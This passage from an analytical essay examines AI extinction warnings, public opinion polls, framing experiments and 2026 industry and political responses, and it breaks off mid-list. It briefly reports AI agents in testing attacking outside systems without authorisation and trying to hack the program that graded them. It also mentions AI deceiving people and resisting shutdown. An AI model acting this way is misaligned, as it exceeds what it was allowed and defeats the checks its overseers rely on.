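Some critics think the warnings mainly benefit the companies they are about. The historian of technology Lee Vinsel coined the word "criti-hype" in 2021 for criticism that accepts a company's boasts about its product but presents the promised wonders as dangers. A warning that a chatbot's successors may end the human race also implies to investors that the company is working on something extraordinarily powerful.

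In his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen accused some executives of wanting AI rules that large companies can afford and start-ups can't. He called them "bootleggers" and the sincere worriers "Baptists", terms he borrowed from the economist Bruce Yandle. Baptists supported America's ban on alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers welcomed it because they sold illegal drink. Four of Fridman's guests made related complaints, including that people can use fear of doom to control regulation.

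Both accusations are plausible for some speakers. Musk called AI a demon in 2014 and helped found OpenAI the next year, so a belief that AI is dangerous can lead someone to build it. But Andreessen's own firm invests in technology start-ups and would gain if governments left them alone, so if a financial interest discredits a view, it discredits his too.

The advertising charge is also hard to square with who gives the warnings. Turing gave his in 1951, and ABC11 notes that the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned less than a decade later that people might be unable to stop machines from pursuing their own objectives. There was no AI industry to promote at the time. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who signed the institute's statement, left Google in 2023 and said he wanted to speak freely about the risks. Yudkowsky and Soares have a book to sell, and nonprofits need donations,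 but people trying to promote AI companies would be unlikely to ask governments to shut down those companies' main project.

On the Fridman podcast, industry executives were if anything less gloomy than academics. In the December results of Truong and colleagues, the odds that a conclusion was pessimistic rather than neutral were about a third lower for executives than for academics, though this difference was only marginally significant. The odds for people from the media and the arts were about 2.4 times those for academics. Executives who thought fear was their best advertisement would presumably have spread more of it. Altman's essay fits this pattern, since it promotes the technology by calling the singularity gentle. Vinsel's complaint still applies to the essay in one respect, because readers who accept the wonders and readers who dread them both believe Altman's account of how powerful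 the product will be.

A proven motive would change how much a warning counts as evidence, but it wouldn't show that the warning was false. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that AI is seriously dangerous, and that executives would issue a warning 60% of the time if it were dangerous and 30% of the time if it weren't, because warnings are good for business. Hearing a warning should then raise the reader's estimate to about 18%. If executives would be equally likely to warn in either case, the estimate should stay at 10%. It should fall below 10% only if executives are more likely to warn when there is no danger, and neither Vinsel's charge nor Andreessen's gives a reason to think that.

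The measures a text proposes are a better guide to whether it serves the companies. A firm that wanted protection from rivals would favour licences that it could obtain and they couldn't. The institute's statement would stop the leading companies along with everyone else, and none of the signatories Hardin names runs one of them. The 2023 extinction statement, which the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic did sign, fits Andreessen's suspicion more easily, because a company could endorse it without changing anything it did.

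## What the public fears and whether framing changes it

The share of Americans who fear that AI could end the human race depends heavily on the question. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 30 September, found that 73% of American adults were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. In a poll for ABC News and The Washington Post about two weeks later, 33% saw a high risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI, according to ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026). Public opinion rarely moves 40 points in two weeks, so most of the gap must come from differences between the polls.

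Other recent polls also vary widely. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey of registered voters by the magazine The Argument. The Blaze's *Most think AI could do this to humanity* (2026) reports a poll by the news site Politico that asked people to grade the risk. Android Central's *AI can do a lot of things* reports a Yahoo and YouGov poll that asked people how likely they thought various statements about AI were.

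| Source | Dates and sample | Answer counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | Released 30 September 2026; US adults | Very or somewhat concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% |
| The Blaze (Politico poll) | 13–15 September 2026; 2,064 US adults | At least a moderate risk that AI destroys humanity | 63% |
| Android Central (Yahoo/YouGov poll) | 23–27 October 2025; 1,770 US adults | "AI will destroy humanity" is somewhat or very likely | 53% |
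| ABC News | 9–13 October 2026; 2,545 US adults | A high risk of human extinction due to the growth of AI | 33% |
| Jain | 29 May–3 June 2026; 3,008 registered voters | Likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI | 27% |

The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*, a reprint of the ABC report, adds that several questions went to only half the sample. The margin of error for those questions is 2.8 points, far too small to explain the differences in the table.

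### Why 73% and 33% can both be right

People can be concerned about something they think is unlikely. A parent may be very concerned about meningitis and still believe their child will almost certainly never catch it. Someone who put the chance of extinction at 5%, as many AI researchers do, could honestly tell Quinnipiac they were very concerned and tell ABC the risk wasn't high.

Quinnipiac's total also combines two answers. Thirty-eight per cent were very concerned, which is close to ABC's 33%, and another 35% were somewhat concerned. Grouping answers differently can change the headline figure even within a single poll. In Politico's, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. A journalist could accurately report that one American in six thinks AI will almost certainly destroy humanity, that more than a third see at least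 a significant risk, or that nearly two-thirds see at least a moderate one.

ABC's figure may also combine two answers. *Dvě třetiny Američanů odmítají nová datová centra*, a Czech report from iDNES.cz that draws on The Washington Post, describes respondents who considered the risk of job losses "high or very high". If the extinction question used the same scale, the 33% includes everyone who chose either answer, and the gap between the polls comes mainly from the difference between being concerned about a risk and calling it high.

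Even the word "concerned" produces different results in different question formats. In March 2026, Quinnipiac asked 1,397 adults how concerned they were about AI in general, and 80% said they were very or somewhat concerned (Quinnipiac University Poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). About ten days later, YouGov (2026) gave 1,099 adults a list of feelings about advances in AI and asked them to choose all that applied. Only 47% chose "concerned", while 54% chose "cautious". Many people will admit to some concern when an interviewer asks about it directly, but wouldn't choose the word to describe themselves.

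Some answers to the Yahoo/YouGov poll seem to contradict each other. Sixty-one per cent thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence, and 63% thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for people to control. At least 24% must therefore have called both likely. Their answers could be consistent if, for example, "somewhat likely" meant little more than "possible" to them. But in that case, the 53% who called it likely that AI would destroy humanity weren't all predicting that it would.

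### People, machines and jobs

Quinnipiac asked respondents which worried them more, and 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity, while 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing the harm. Because respondents had to choose, the results don't show how many feared both. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports a YouGov survey of 2,051 adults, conducted from 16 to 18 September, that measured each worry separately. Most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, and even more worried that people would use the models to do so.

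Fear of misuse doesn't depend on the premises of the singularity argument. Someone can worry about a criminal with a powerful tool without believing that machines will improve themselves or become unpredictable.

In the ABC poll, extinction ranked below the other dangers for which ABC reported figures:

| Possible consequence of the growth of AI | See a high risk |
|---|---|
| AI hacking secure computer systems | 73% |
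| Many jobs disappearing | 65% |
| People losing the ability to make their own decisions without AI | 62% |
| Greater economic inequality | 54% |
| Human extinction | 33% |

The hacking figure could reflect fear of people using AI to attack or fear of AI agents starting attacks without instructions. Majorities in every party saw a high risk of hacking, but the parties differed more on extinction, which 40% of Democrats and 24% of Republicans called a high risk.

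Fears about control and work often occur together. A poll by the Associated Press and NORC, a research organisation, found that 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about eight in ten thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and roughly as many said the same about protecting workers. One respondent, a truck driver from Minnesota, mentioned *The Terminator* in his interview, but his main worry was that self-driving trucks would take his job.

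Chapman University's annual survey of American fears found similar results. Popular Science reports that 51.9% of more than 1,200 respondents feared AI harming the political process and 49.7% feared it hurting the economy. The most common fear was corrupt government officials, at 61.1%. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) lists the political fear third and the economic one seventh, but the margin of error was almost four points, so the order from third to tenth place means little.

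A Reuters/Ipsos poll of more than 4,400 adults in August 2025 came closer to measuring concern about unpredictability. Futurism's *The Average Person Is Far More Scared of AI Than Excited* reports that 67% thought AI would have consequences beyond our control. But being unable to control something is different from being unable to predict it. People can predict an eclipse but can't stop it, and a casino controls roulette well enough to make money without being able to predict the next spin.

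### What the Future of Life Institute asked

The Future of Life Institute, which wants superintelligence prohibited, commissioned a survey of 2,000 American adults. The interviews ended on 5 October 2025, seventeen days before the institute released its statement. *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), by the pollster Bryson Gillette, found that 66% considered the potential extinction of humanity a good reason not to develop superhuman AI.

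A person could think extinction would be an excellent reason to stop if it were a real possibility, and also think it has no chance of happening, so this figure doesn't measure how many people expect extinction. Another 23% called it a bad reason, presumably because most of them didn't believe in the danger.

Before answering, respondents read a short description of superhuman AI. According to this description, many AI researchers believe machines could go from expert to superhuman level within months or even weeks by speeding up their own improvement. Proponents were said to expect "enormous benefits" and critics to warn of "extreme risks". The treatment of benefits and risks was fairly even-handed, but the description presented a fast intelligence explosion as a common view among researchers without mentioning the reasons to doubt it, such as Thorstad's argument that good ideas become harder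 to find.

Respondents also hardly distinguished one risk from another. Between 61% and 66% were persuaded by each of six possible risks, including extinction, concentration of power and changes in human values. But 67% also thought solving all major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop the technology. Many people seem to have accepted whatever reason they were given, for or against developing it.

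Bryson Gillette reports that people who knew more about AI worried more. Of those who scored high on a test of what AI can already do, 79% thought extinction was a good reason not to proceed, compared with 48% of those who scored low. But respondents earned points for knowing that AI can deceive people and can act to prevent its own shutdown. Someone inclined to believe alarming claims about AI would get these questions right without knowing much about it, so the scores partly measure the worry they are supposed to explain.

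Organisations with the opposite interest also pay for polls. Ipsos (2026) interviewed roughly 21,000 adults in 21 countries in autumn 2025 for Google, which sells AI products, so that survey's questions need the same scrutiny.

### Before and after the summer of 2026

Many people in the industry warned about superintelligence in 2026, so if such warnings strongly affect public opinion, that year's polls should show it. The best test is to compare answers to the same question over time. Pew Research Center (2026) has repeatedly asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) covers two waves of a survey about the next ten years. Reuters' *Half of Americans fear AI could put someone in their household out* (2026) includes a comparison with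 2023.

| Source | Answer | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | AI will do more harm than good in people's day-to-day lives | 44% (April 2025) | 55% (March 2026) |
| Quinnipiac University Poll | The same | 55% (March 2026) | 53% (September 2026) |
| Pew Research Center | More concerned than excited | 50% (June 2025) | 52% (June 2026) |
| Reuters | Worried about the increased use of AI | 68% (2023) | 73% (June 2026) |
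| Annenberg Public Policy Center | AI's impact on the US over ten years will be negative | 42% (February–March 2026) | 39% (June–July 2026) |
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | Oppose new data centres in their area | 49% (February–March 2026) | 61% (June–July 2026) |

In Quinnipiac's polls, the share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good rose by eleven points in the year before March 2026. It then fell by two points over a summer of warnings about rogue AI agents, a change smaller than the March poll's 3.3-point margin of error. Part of the earlier rise came from people making up their minds, since the share with no opinion fell from 18% to 11%, while the share expecting more good than harm fell only from 38% to 34%.

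But the question was about day-to-day life. A person could become terrified of extinction and still expect AI to be helpful in daily life, so the flat trend doesn't show that the warnings had no effect on fear of extinction. There is no earlier Quinnipiac figure to compare with its 73% for human survival, and a comparison with another pollster's question would bring back the problems of wording. Fear of extinction could still have risen sharply that summer.

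Annenberg's survey is especially useful because 1,241 people took part in both waves, so differences between two samples can't explain the results. The share of these people who expected a negative impact fell by 1.4 points, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of 5.1 to a rise of 2.3, so there may have been no change. The second wave ended on 19 July, too early to measure any effect of the September warnings, and neither wave included a question about extinction.

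Among the same people, opposition to data centres rose by more than twelve points in four months, so opinions about AI can move quickly when the subject is a nearby building. Gallup (2026) also found that attitudes had become less positive after two years of improvement, particularly among young adults, so the other polls may be missing some changes in opinion.

AI's place on Chapman's 2026 list of fears is not evidence that fear of AI is rising. Marketplace presented AI as climbing the list because it entered the top ten for the first time that year, but according to Popular Science, Chapman had not asked about AI before.

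Americans may be unusually worried, too. For *How People Around the World View AI* (2025), Pew asked its question about concern and excitement in 25 countries. In the median country, 34% were more concerned than excited, compared with about half in the United States and Italy and 16% in South Korea. People everywhere could read much the same warnings from the same few companies, so the warnings alone can't explain these differences.

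### What experiments have found

Polls can't show whether warnings cause fear, because people who are already worried may pay more attention to warnings. Researchers instead randomly assign people to see different versions of the same material and compare their answers. A difference caused by how the material is presented is called a framing effect.

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, used this method to test the common complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), they ran three online experiments with about 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic danger, while others saw headlines about present problems, such as discrimination and misinformation,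 or about benefits.

The catastrophic headlines made people more concerned about catastrophe without reducing their concern about present harms. Overall, participants worried more about present harms than about catastrophe, the same order as in the ABC poll.

This is good evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, that one fear pushes out the other in people's minds. But people answering a survey can say they are very concerned about everything, while newspapers have limited space and parliaments have limited time. The experiments don't rule out that extinction could crowd out discrimination in news coverage and parliamentary debate, even if every reader went on worrying about both.

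We also can't tell from them which part of a catastrophic headline is responsible for any concern it raises. Such a headline may combine a terrible outcome, a famous name and a suggestion that nobody understands the technology.

A Harvard event study from March 2026 reported a much larger change in a much smaller group. It matched the answers of 89 people who had chosen to attend, and their median estimate of the risk rose from 50% to 70%. Newcomers to the subject raised their estimates, but self-described experts didn't.

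For one person, moving from 50% to 70% is a substantial change of mind. It would take evidence about 2.3 times as likely to appear if the danger were real as if it weren't. But a median can jump without many people moving. If 45 of the 89 had answered 50% and the other 44 had answered 70%, the median would be 50%, and one person switching from 50% to 70% would raise it to 70%. The rise among newcomers suggests a larger shift than that, but the medians alone don't show how much larger.

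The audience was also unusual. Its initial median estimate was 50%, ten times the median among AI Impacts' researchers. People who choose to attend such an event may be more willing than most to take the danger seriously, and they may also guess which answer the organisers hope for. The experts may have already heard the arguments and allowed for them, or they may have been more attached to their opinions. With so few people, it would be hard to tell these explanations apart.

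Field's short warning barely changed the views of people with AI training or experience. Taken with the Harvard result, this suggests that arguments about AI risk have the most effect on people who haven't heard them before. Neither sample was large or representative enough to establish that.

### From believing to acting

The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, and the Seismic Foundation, which tries to raise public awareness of AI's risks, argue that messages about extinction fail to mobilise people. This doesn't imply that nobody believes the messages, since a person can accept that AI may kill everyone and still do nothing about it.

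In Jain's poll, 27% of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but only 6% listed AI among their two most important issues. About 2% did both, since 25% thought extinction likely and didn't list AI. So only around 7% of the voters who expected extinction listed AI, compared with 5% or 6% of everyone else. Rounding makes these shares uncertain, but expecting extinction seems to have had surprisingly little effect on whether voters made AI a priority.

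Jain concludes in the title that these voters "don't care", which goes too far. Respondents could choose only two issues, and somebody struggling to pay the rent may put prices and wages first without being indifferent to extinction. Some may also think no politician could do anything about it. Others may have called extinction "likely" without meaning it the way they would if they called rain likely.

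People support restrictions when pollsters propose them. In September, 86% of Quinnipiac's respondents wanted AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development, and 30% wanted the companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. Politico's poll found 48% in favour of a pause and 31% in favour of continuing. But agreeing with a proposal in a poll takes a respondent no effort, and campaigners need people who will vote on an issue, give money or turn up at a meeting.

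Opposition to data centres shows what can bring people that far. Two-thirds of respondents in the ABC poll opposed new data centres anywhere in the country, and 72% opposed one in their own community. In March, Quinnipiac asked opponents of local data centres for their reasons, and 72% cited electricity costs, 64% water use and 41% noise. A message about bills and water therefore has an obvious audience. But Quinnipiac offered only those three reasons, so its poll couldn't show whether anyone opposed data centres out of fear of superintelligence.

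This evidence shows that people who believe AI could cause extinction tend to give it little political priority, and that people strongly oppose data centres for more ordinary reasons. It doesn't prove that extinction messages fail. Testing that would mean giving similar groups either an extinction message or a message about bills, then counting how many people in each group wrote to a politician. If both messages worked, there might be no need to choose between them, since Hoes and Gilardi found that people can worry about distant and present dangers at the same time.

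Distrust of AI leaders is a less serious obstacle to their warnings being believed than one might expect. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. However, TRT Haber's *ABD'lilerin çoğu yapay zekanın insanlığı yok edebileceğini düşünüyor*, a Turkish report on the Politico poll, says that about half of respondents thought AI executives believed their own warnings, while only 26% called the warnings a marketing strategy. These views are compatible, because someone may distrust a company's promises and still believe its admission that its product is dangerous.

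### Dread and the unknown

The psychologist Paul Slovic studied why people fear some hazards far more than the number of deaths would suggest. In *Perception of Risk* (1987), he describes studies in which volunteers rated dozens of activities and technologies on qualities such as how new, how deadly and how controllable they were. Some of these ratings tended to rise and fall together, which allowed him to reduce most of them to two dimensions:

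- **Dread** is high when a hazard seems uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal, and when the people who bear the risk aren't the ones who benefit.
- **The unknown** is high when people can't observe the hazard, when science doesn't understand it well, and when it is new or slow to show its effects.

Nuclear reactor accidents scored high on both dread and unfamiliarity, and bicycles scored low on both. Microwave ovens, still fairly new at the time, seemed unfamiliar but not especially dreadful. Dread affected people's judgements more than unfamiliarity did. The more they dreaded a hazard, the riskier they thought it was and the more strictly they wanted governments to regulate it. Experts' judgements of risk followed expected deaths per year much more closely.

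The claim that nobody can foresee what a superintelligence will do belongs mainly to the second dimension, while the claims that nobody could control it and that it might kill everyone belong to the first. If people judge AI as they judge Slovic's other hazards, warnings about loss of control should frighten them more than warnings about unpredictability. This would also explain why people can hear that AI is unpredictable without being alarmed, much as most owners of microwave ovens used them without understanding how they worked.

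Slovic's volunteers didn't rate AI, however, and the two dimensions may be hard to separate for a machine with goals. Unlike a mysterious chemical, an intelligent opponent might look for ways around people's precautions, and it is hard to control partly because people don't know what it will do next.

The evidence is mixed on whether unfamiliarity drives the fear of AI. Marketplace reports that frequent users in the Chapman survey worried less, and in Annenberg's second wave only 29% of heavy users expected AI to affect the country badly, compared with 54% of people who hadn't used it in the past month. But fear may keep people from using AI. By contrast, in Quinnipiac's March poll, half of those who felt they knew a great deal about AI were very concerned about it, compared with 31% of those who felt they knew hardly anything. Young adults in the Annenberg survey were also more likely than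 older people to use AI many times a month, yet more likely to expect a bad outcome.

Most people also don't answer as though the future were unforeseeable. When Annenberg asked in the summer about the effect of AI on the United States over ten years, only 8% said they weren't sure. Another 35% expected the good and bad effects to be equal, though some of them may have chosen that answer because they had no idea. The rest predicted a mainly good or mainly bad effect.

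No experiment seems to have varied only whether AI is described as unpredictable. The closest published work compares headlines or warnings that differ in several ways at once, so nobody knows whether the statement "we can't foresee what it will do" by itself frightens people, reassures them or has no effect.

Such an experiment wouldn't be difficult. Researchers could describe a machine far more capable than any person to two groups, without mentioning harm. One group would read that scientists can foresee the machine's main effects, and the other that nobody can. A difference between the groups' responses would show that unpredictability matters, but not why. The second group might dislike not knowing, or might infer that an unpredictable machine is more likely to cause a disaster.

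A second pair of texts, modeled on Ellsberg's urns, could separate these explanations. One would put the chance of disaster at 5%, and the other would give only a range of 0% to 10%. If the range worried people more, even though its midpoint is also 5%, that would suggest ambiguity aversion. If unpredictability raised concern only when the texts gave no probability, people would probably be treating it as a sign of danger.

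Detecting a five-point difference in the share of worried people would normally take about 1,600 participants for each text, or 6,400 for all four. Hoes and Gilardi recruited more than that. Researchers would also have to ask about action, since someone who fears the machine more because nobody can predict it might still conclude that trying to regulate it is pointless.

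## How business and political leaders respond

Executives of ordinary companies buy AI systems, heads of AI companies build them, and heads of government can restrict them. Any of these leaders could believe a warning about superintelligence and still have reasons not to act on it.

### The chief executives at Yale

The best-known figure on business leaders comes from a survey that Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a management professor at Yale, ran at an online event in June 2023. Egan reports in *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity* that 119 chief executives responded, including the heads of Walmart and Coca-Cola. Thirty-four per cent said AI could destroy humanity within ten years, 8% within five, and 58% said it could never happen and they weren't worried.

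The 42% in the headline is the sum of the first two answers. It includes everyone who thought AI *could* destroy humanity, whether they put the chance at 1% or at 90%. There was also no reported answer between ten years and never, so an executive who expected the danger in thirty years had no obvious answer to choose.

On a separate question, 42% said the potential catastrophe was overstated, fewer than had said "never" to the earlier one. If everyone answered both questions, at least 16% of the executives, about 19 people, said both that AI could never destroy humanity and that the danger wasn't overstated. They may have had a smaller catastrophe in mind, or answered a quick poll without much thought. Only 13% thought the opportunity was overstated, so at least 45% thought that neither the danger nor the opportunity was.

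The event was invitation-only, as Taylor notes. Because Yale chose whom to invite and the guests chose whether to come, the error on the 42% could be much larger than the margin of about nine points for a random sample of 119, and nobody can calculate it. CNN named some of the participants but did not report their individual answers. The poll is good evidence that dozens of prominent executives took the danger seriously a few weeks after the extinction statement, but poor evidence of how widely chief executives in general shared that view.

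Sonnenfeld polled another gathering in Washington in mid-September 2026, days after President Trump had called fears of AI a hoax. jabarpos.id's *Ancaman AI Bukan Hoaks Ini Kata Bos Besar*, an Indonesian report that draws on The Wall Street Journal, says that 93% of respondents thought Trump was wrong to call catastrophic danger from AI a hoax. Many of the executives came from companies outside the technology industry, such as the toolmaker Snap-on and the glassmaker Corning.

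Someone who sees a 1% chance of catastrophe, or who worries only about hackers, can reject the word "hoax", so fear among executives did not necessarily rise from 42% to 93% in three years. The poll also included only dozens of people. Its anonymity was useful, though, because many executives didn't want to contradict the administration in public. In the same poll, 88% thought Trump should raise cooperation on AI safety guidelines with China, and about three-quarters expected him not to push for shared limits.

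### What ordinary companies worry about

Larger surveys of executives mostly cover money, jobs and security. The sources are The Conference Board's *Survey* (2026), BusinessWorld's *For CEOs this 2026* (2026), Associations Now's *A Path for CEOs on AI* (2026) and Fox Business' *Top CEOs brace for downturn, warn US economy will worsen*.

| Source | Who answered | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| The Conference Board | Over 750 chief executives, published January 2026 | 33% said their top AI priority was measuring its financial return (46% in the US) |
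| BusinessWorld (PwC survey) | 4,454 chief executives in 95 countries, autumn 2025 | 56% had seen no significant financial benefit from AI |
| Associations Now (Dataiku survey) | Chief executives, 2026 | 80% felt their jobs were at risk if AI brought no clear wins this year |
| Associations Now (Boston Consulting Group survey) | Chief executives, 2026 | 61% said their boards were rushing into AI |
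| Fox Business (Conference Board survey) | 141 chief executives, second quarter of 2026 | Nearly two-thirds ranked cyber risks among the top risks to their industries |

Some of these answers are about ordinary business risks, though they could be mistaken for fear of superintelligence. The 38% of American chief executives who told the Conference Board that AI would have a negative impact in 2026 meant an impact on their own companies. In Dataiku's survey, the 57% who said that an AI failure could set off a crisis meant one that cost them customers' trust or damaged their brand. The cyber figure predates July 2026, when AI agents broke into another company's systems, so it can't be a reaction to that break-in.

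An executive can believe that AI might kill everyone and still buy more of it. If a toolmaker refused to use AI, the risk of extinction would hardly change, but the company might lose business and its chief executive might lose his job. An ordinary company's AI purchases are therefore weak evidence of what its leaders believe. The heads of the few companies that build the most advanced systems can't as easily claim that refusing would hardly change the risk.

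### From the July attack to the September essay

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked outside systems without authorisation. Anthropic and other developers had similar but less severe incidents. Financial Express' *‘Fear plays into China’s hands’* reports that thousands of people at AI companies signed an open letter that month, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the American government to get involved in regulating AI. In early September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives.

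Anthropic's chief executive published his own proposal that weekend. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, wrote that companies must slow the rate at which they make AI models more capable, though they need not stop training them. He set out three steps:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators the access an employee has, so they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
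2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed only to the first step. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace frontier AI development and said OpenAI would take the first step too. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support, according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

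Musk wrote "Dario is right". Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he then said research itself was unlikely to slow, but companies could keep new capabilities from the public. That leaves out much of the proposal. OpenAI's agents attacked while still in internal testing, so delaying their public release would not have prevented the attack.

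In *‘They must be doing it for ulterior reasons’*, Hong (2026) reports that Jensen Huang put the chance of an AI doomsday at 0% and called the leaders who warned of one irresponsible. Huang's company, Nvidia, makes the chips that most AI developers rely on. A slowdown in AI development would probably hurt its sales, so his motives are as open to question as those of the people he criticises.

### Unpredictability or observed conduct

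Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer because AI systems increasingly help to build their successors. He feared that this progress could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems. This is the closest he comes to the event-horizon claim, but it is much weaker, because if understanding can keep up when development slows, the systems aren't unknowable in principle. The evidence for a drastic acceleration is also disputed. In the same week, Cunningham and colleagues estimated that the feedback from AI helping to build better AI was still too weak to sustain itself.

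Amodei's second reason was what the agents did in July. He said they attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and tried to hack the program that graded their performance. Investigators can check those claims. He then forecast that within six to twelve months such a swarm might be able to take over the internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gave no probability, and nobody can check the forecast until 2027.

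Both reasons support a slowdown only if companies use the time. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with it. He writes that studying the dangers of those early models was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He thinks today's models are capable enough to teach researchers a lot, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. Researchers would keep building and testing during that time, so they would keep learning. But Amodei's case depends on how much of the risk would go away, which he doesn't estimate.

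Amodei's opponents don't appeal to unpredictability either. Huang's 0% is a bolder prediction than any in Amodei's essay. He probably meant only that the chance was negligible, since a literal 0% would mean that no evidence could change his mind.

Amodei, Huang and Trump all argued from what they expected to happen, and none of them treated uncertainty as the main reason to slow down or carry on. Business Today fairly concluded that nobody knows whether the warnings are right, but its claim that the debate was really about this uncertainty doesn't match the three men's arguments.

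### Why companies warn and build at once

Umoh points out in *AI leaders are warning the race is dangerous* that the limits Amodei proposes depend on the whole industry, and that a warning must eventually change what a company does. David Sacks, who co-chairs Trump's council of science advisers, argued more bluntly that if unreleased models are dangerous, the companies should slow down themselves instead of asking the government to step in.

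Companies usually defend racing by arguing that slowing down alone would put them at a disadvantage. Suppose two companies each value a joint slowdown at 3 and a joint race at 1. If only one slows down, it gets 0 and the other gets 4. Each company does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and get 1, although both would prefer the joint slowdown. A chief executive in this position can sincerely ask for a rule that binds everyone while refusing to slow down first.

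But these numbers are based on the assumption that winning a dangerous race is worth more than a joint slowdown. If the race ends in extinction, the winner dies too, so a company that takes extinction seriously needs a further reason to race. It might believe that slowing down alone would do little to reduce the danger, or that the world is safer with that company in front.

The second reason, given by Anthropic, is that if powerful AI is coming anyway, companies that care about safety had better be among the leaders. Lawfare quotes the company's description of its work as "a calculated bet". But every company can make the same bet about itself, and if each leading company thinks it is the careful one, they will all race. Amodei told CNN that Anthropic was a "more responsible player", but Coxon, who had seen both companies from the inside, thought neither was acting responsibly.

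In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei answers that Anthropic's purpose is to set an example that competition forces others to follow, not to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. Altman's promise to match the outside evaluators is some evidence that this works, at least for measures that don't make a company lose its lead. Amodei admits that the strategy has a drawback, because being ahead gives a company more influence but also speeds up the whole field.

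The sequel also argues that the chance of disaster from AI is not fixed, because it depends on how people build the systems. That is a good reason to care about who builds them. Amodei adds that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely, but this promise would be worth more if the company said what evidence would persuade it.

Others attribute the warnings to self-interest. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that Anthropic has confidentially submitted a draft prospectus to American regulators, the first formal step towards selling shares to the public. ITPro's *Trump says AI concerns a "hoax" in on stage call* reports suspicions that the warnings were meant to boost that sale, to let AI companies regulate themselves, or to hold back rivals such as China. Limits on progress could also benefit whoever is ahead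 when the limits take effect, and Alberto thinks two American companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, dominate the frontier.

AI-related shares fell worldwide on the Monday after Amodei's essay. This counts somewhat against the theory that the warnings were an advertisement to investors, but not decisively, because Anthropic's own shares weren't on the market. Investors may also have sold other shares because they believed AI was powerful and feared that governments would restrict it.

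A public prospectus would be a better test of what a company's leaders believe about AI's risks than an interview or an essay, because it has to describe the main risks to the business, and investors can sue if it misleads them. But lawyers tend to list every risk they can think of, so a paragraph about losing control of AI wouldn't prove that the leaders expected it.

Both the race and self-interest can drive companies, and either would explain much of what they have done. Outside evaluators are a small burden for a leading company, and shared limits would also bind its rivals. Restraint would be better evidence of sincerity if the company lost money or its lead while its rivals carried on. Amodei says Anthropic has chosen such restraint at many points, though he is hardly neutral. According to Fortune (2026), in June the company was still restricting its Mythos model to trusted partners,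 including banks and large technology companies, after adding 150 organisations. That presumably meant turning away customers, but it also protected Anthropic from blame if somebody misused the model.

### Trump's words

Trump responded to the warnings within a day or so. Hindustan Times' *Trump slams AI critics after Anthropic CEO, OpenAI chief raise alarm* reports that on a visit to Ireland he blamed "negative forces" for bringing up "things that won't happen". The next day, 14 September, he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president. He also phoned Huang, who was on stage at a Los Angeles conference and who put the call on speaker. Trump told the audience that AI would not take over the world and that "the whole thing is a hoax".

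Trump opposed a slowdown, arguing that AI makes people and states wealthy and that China would benefit if America held back. The second argument resembles Cowen's, though Cowen, unlike Trump, accepts that the long-term effects are unknown.

The clips that circulated tend to leave out what he said next. CBN's *'Whole Thing Is a Hoax'* quotes him as adding that "we have to be a little bit careful" and act prudently, but that this didn't mean stopping an industry. Someone can consistently think that a robot takeover is absurd and that companies should stop their systems from hacking people.

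The Chinese state newspaper Global Times was also suspicious. According to Alberto, it described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to curb China's development and keep it out of the governance of AI. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* gives that reading some support, reporting that Amodei wants to keep restricting China's access to advanced chips. Trump, by contrast, said the warnings helped China. Both could be partly right, because a slowdown in America alone would help China, but a worldwide slowdown combined with chip restrictions would not.

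### The White House Accord

On 29 September, two weeks after the telephone call, Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. The companies agreed to four layers of oversight:

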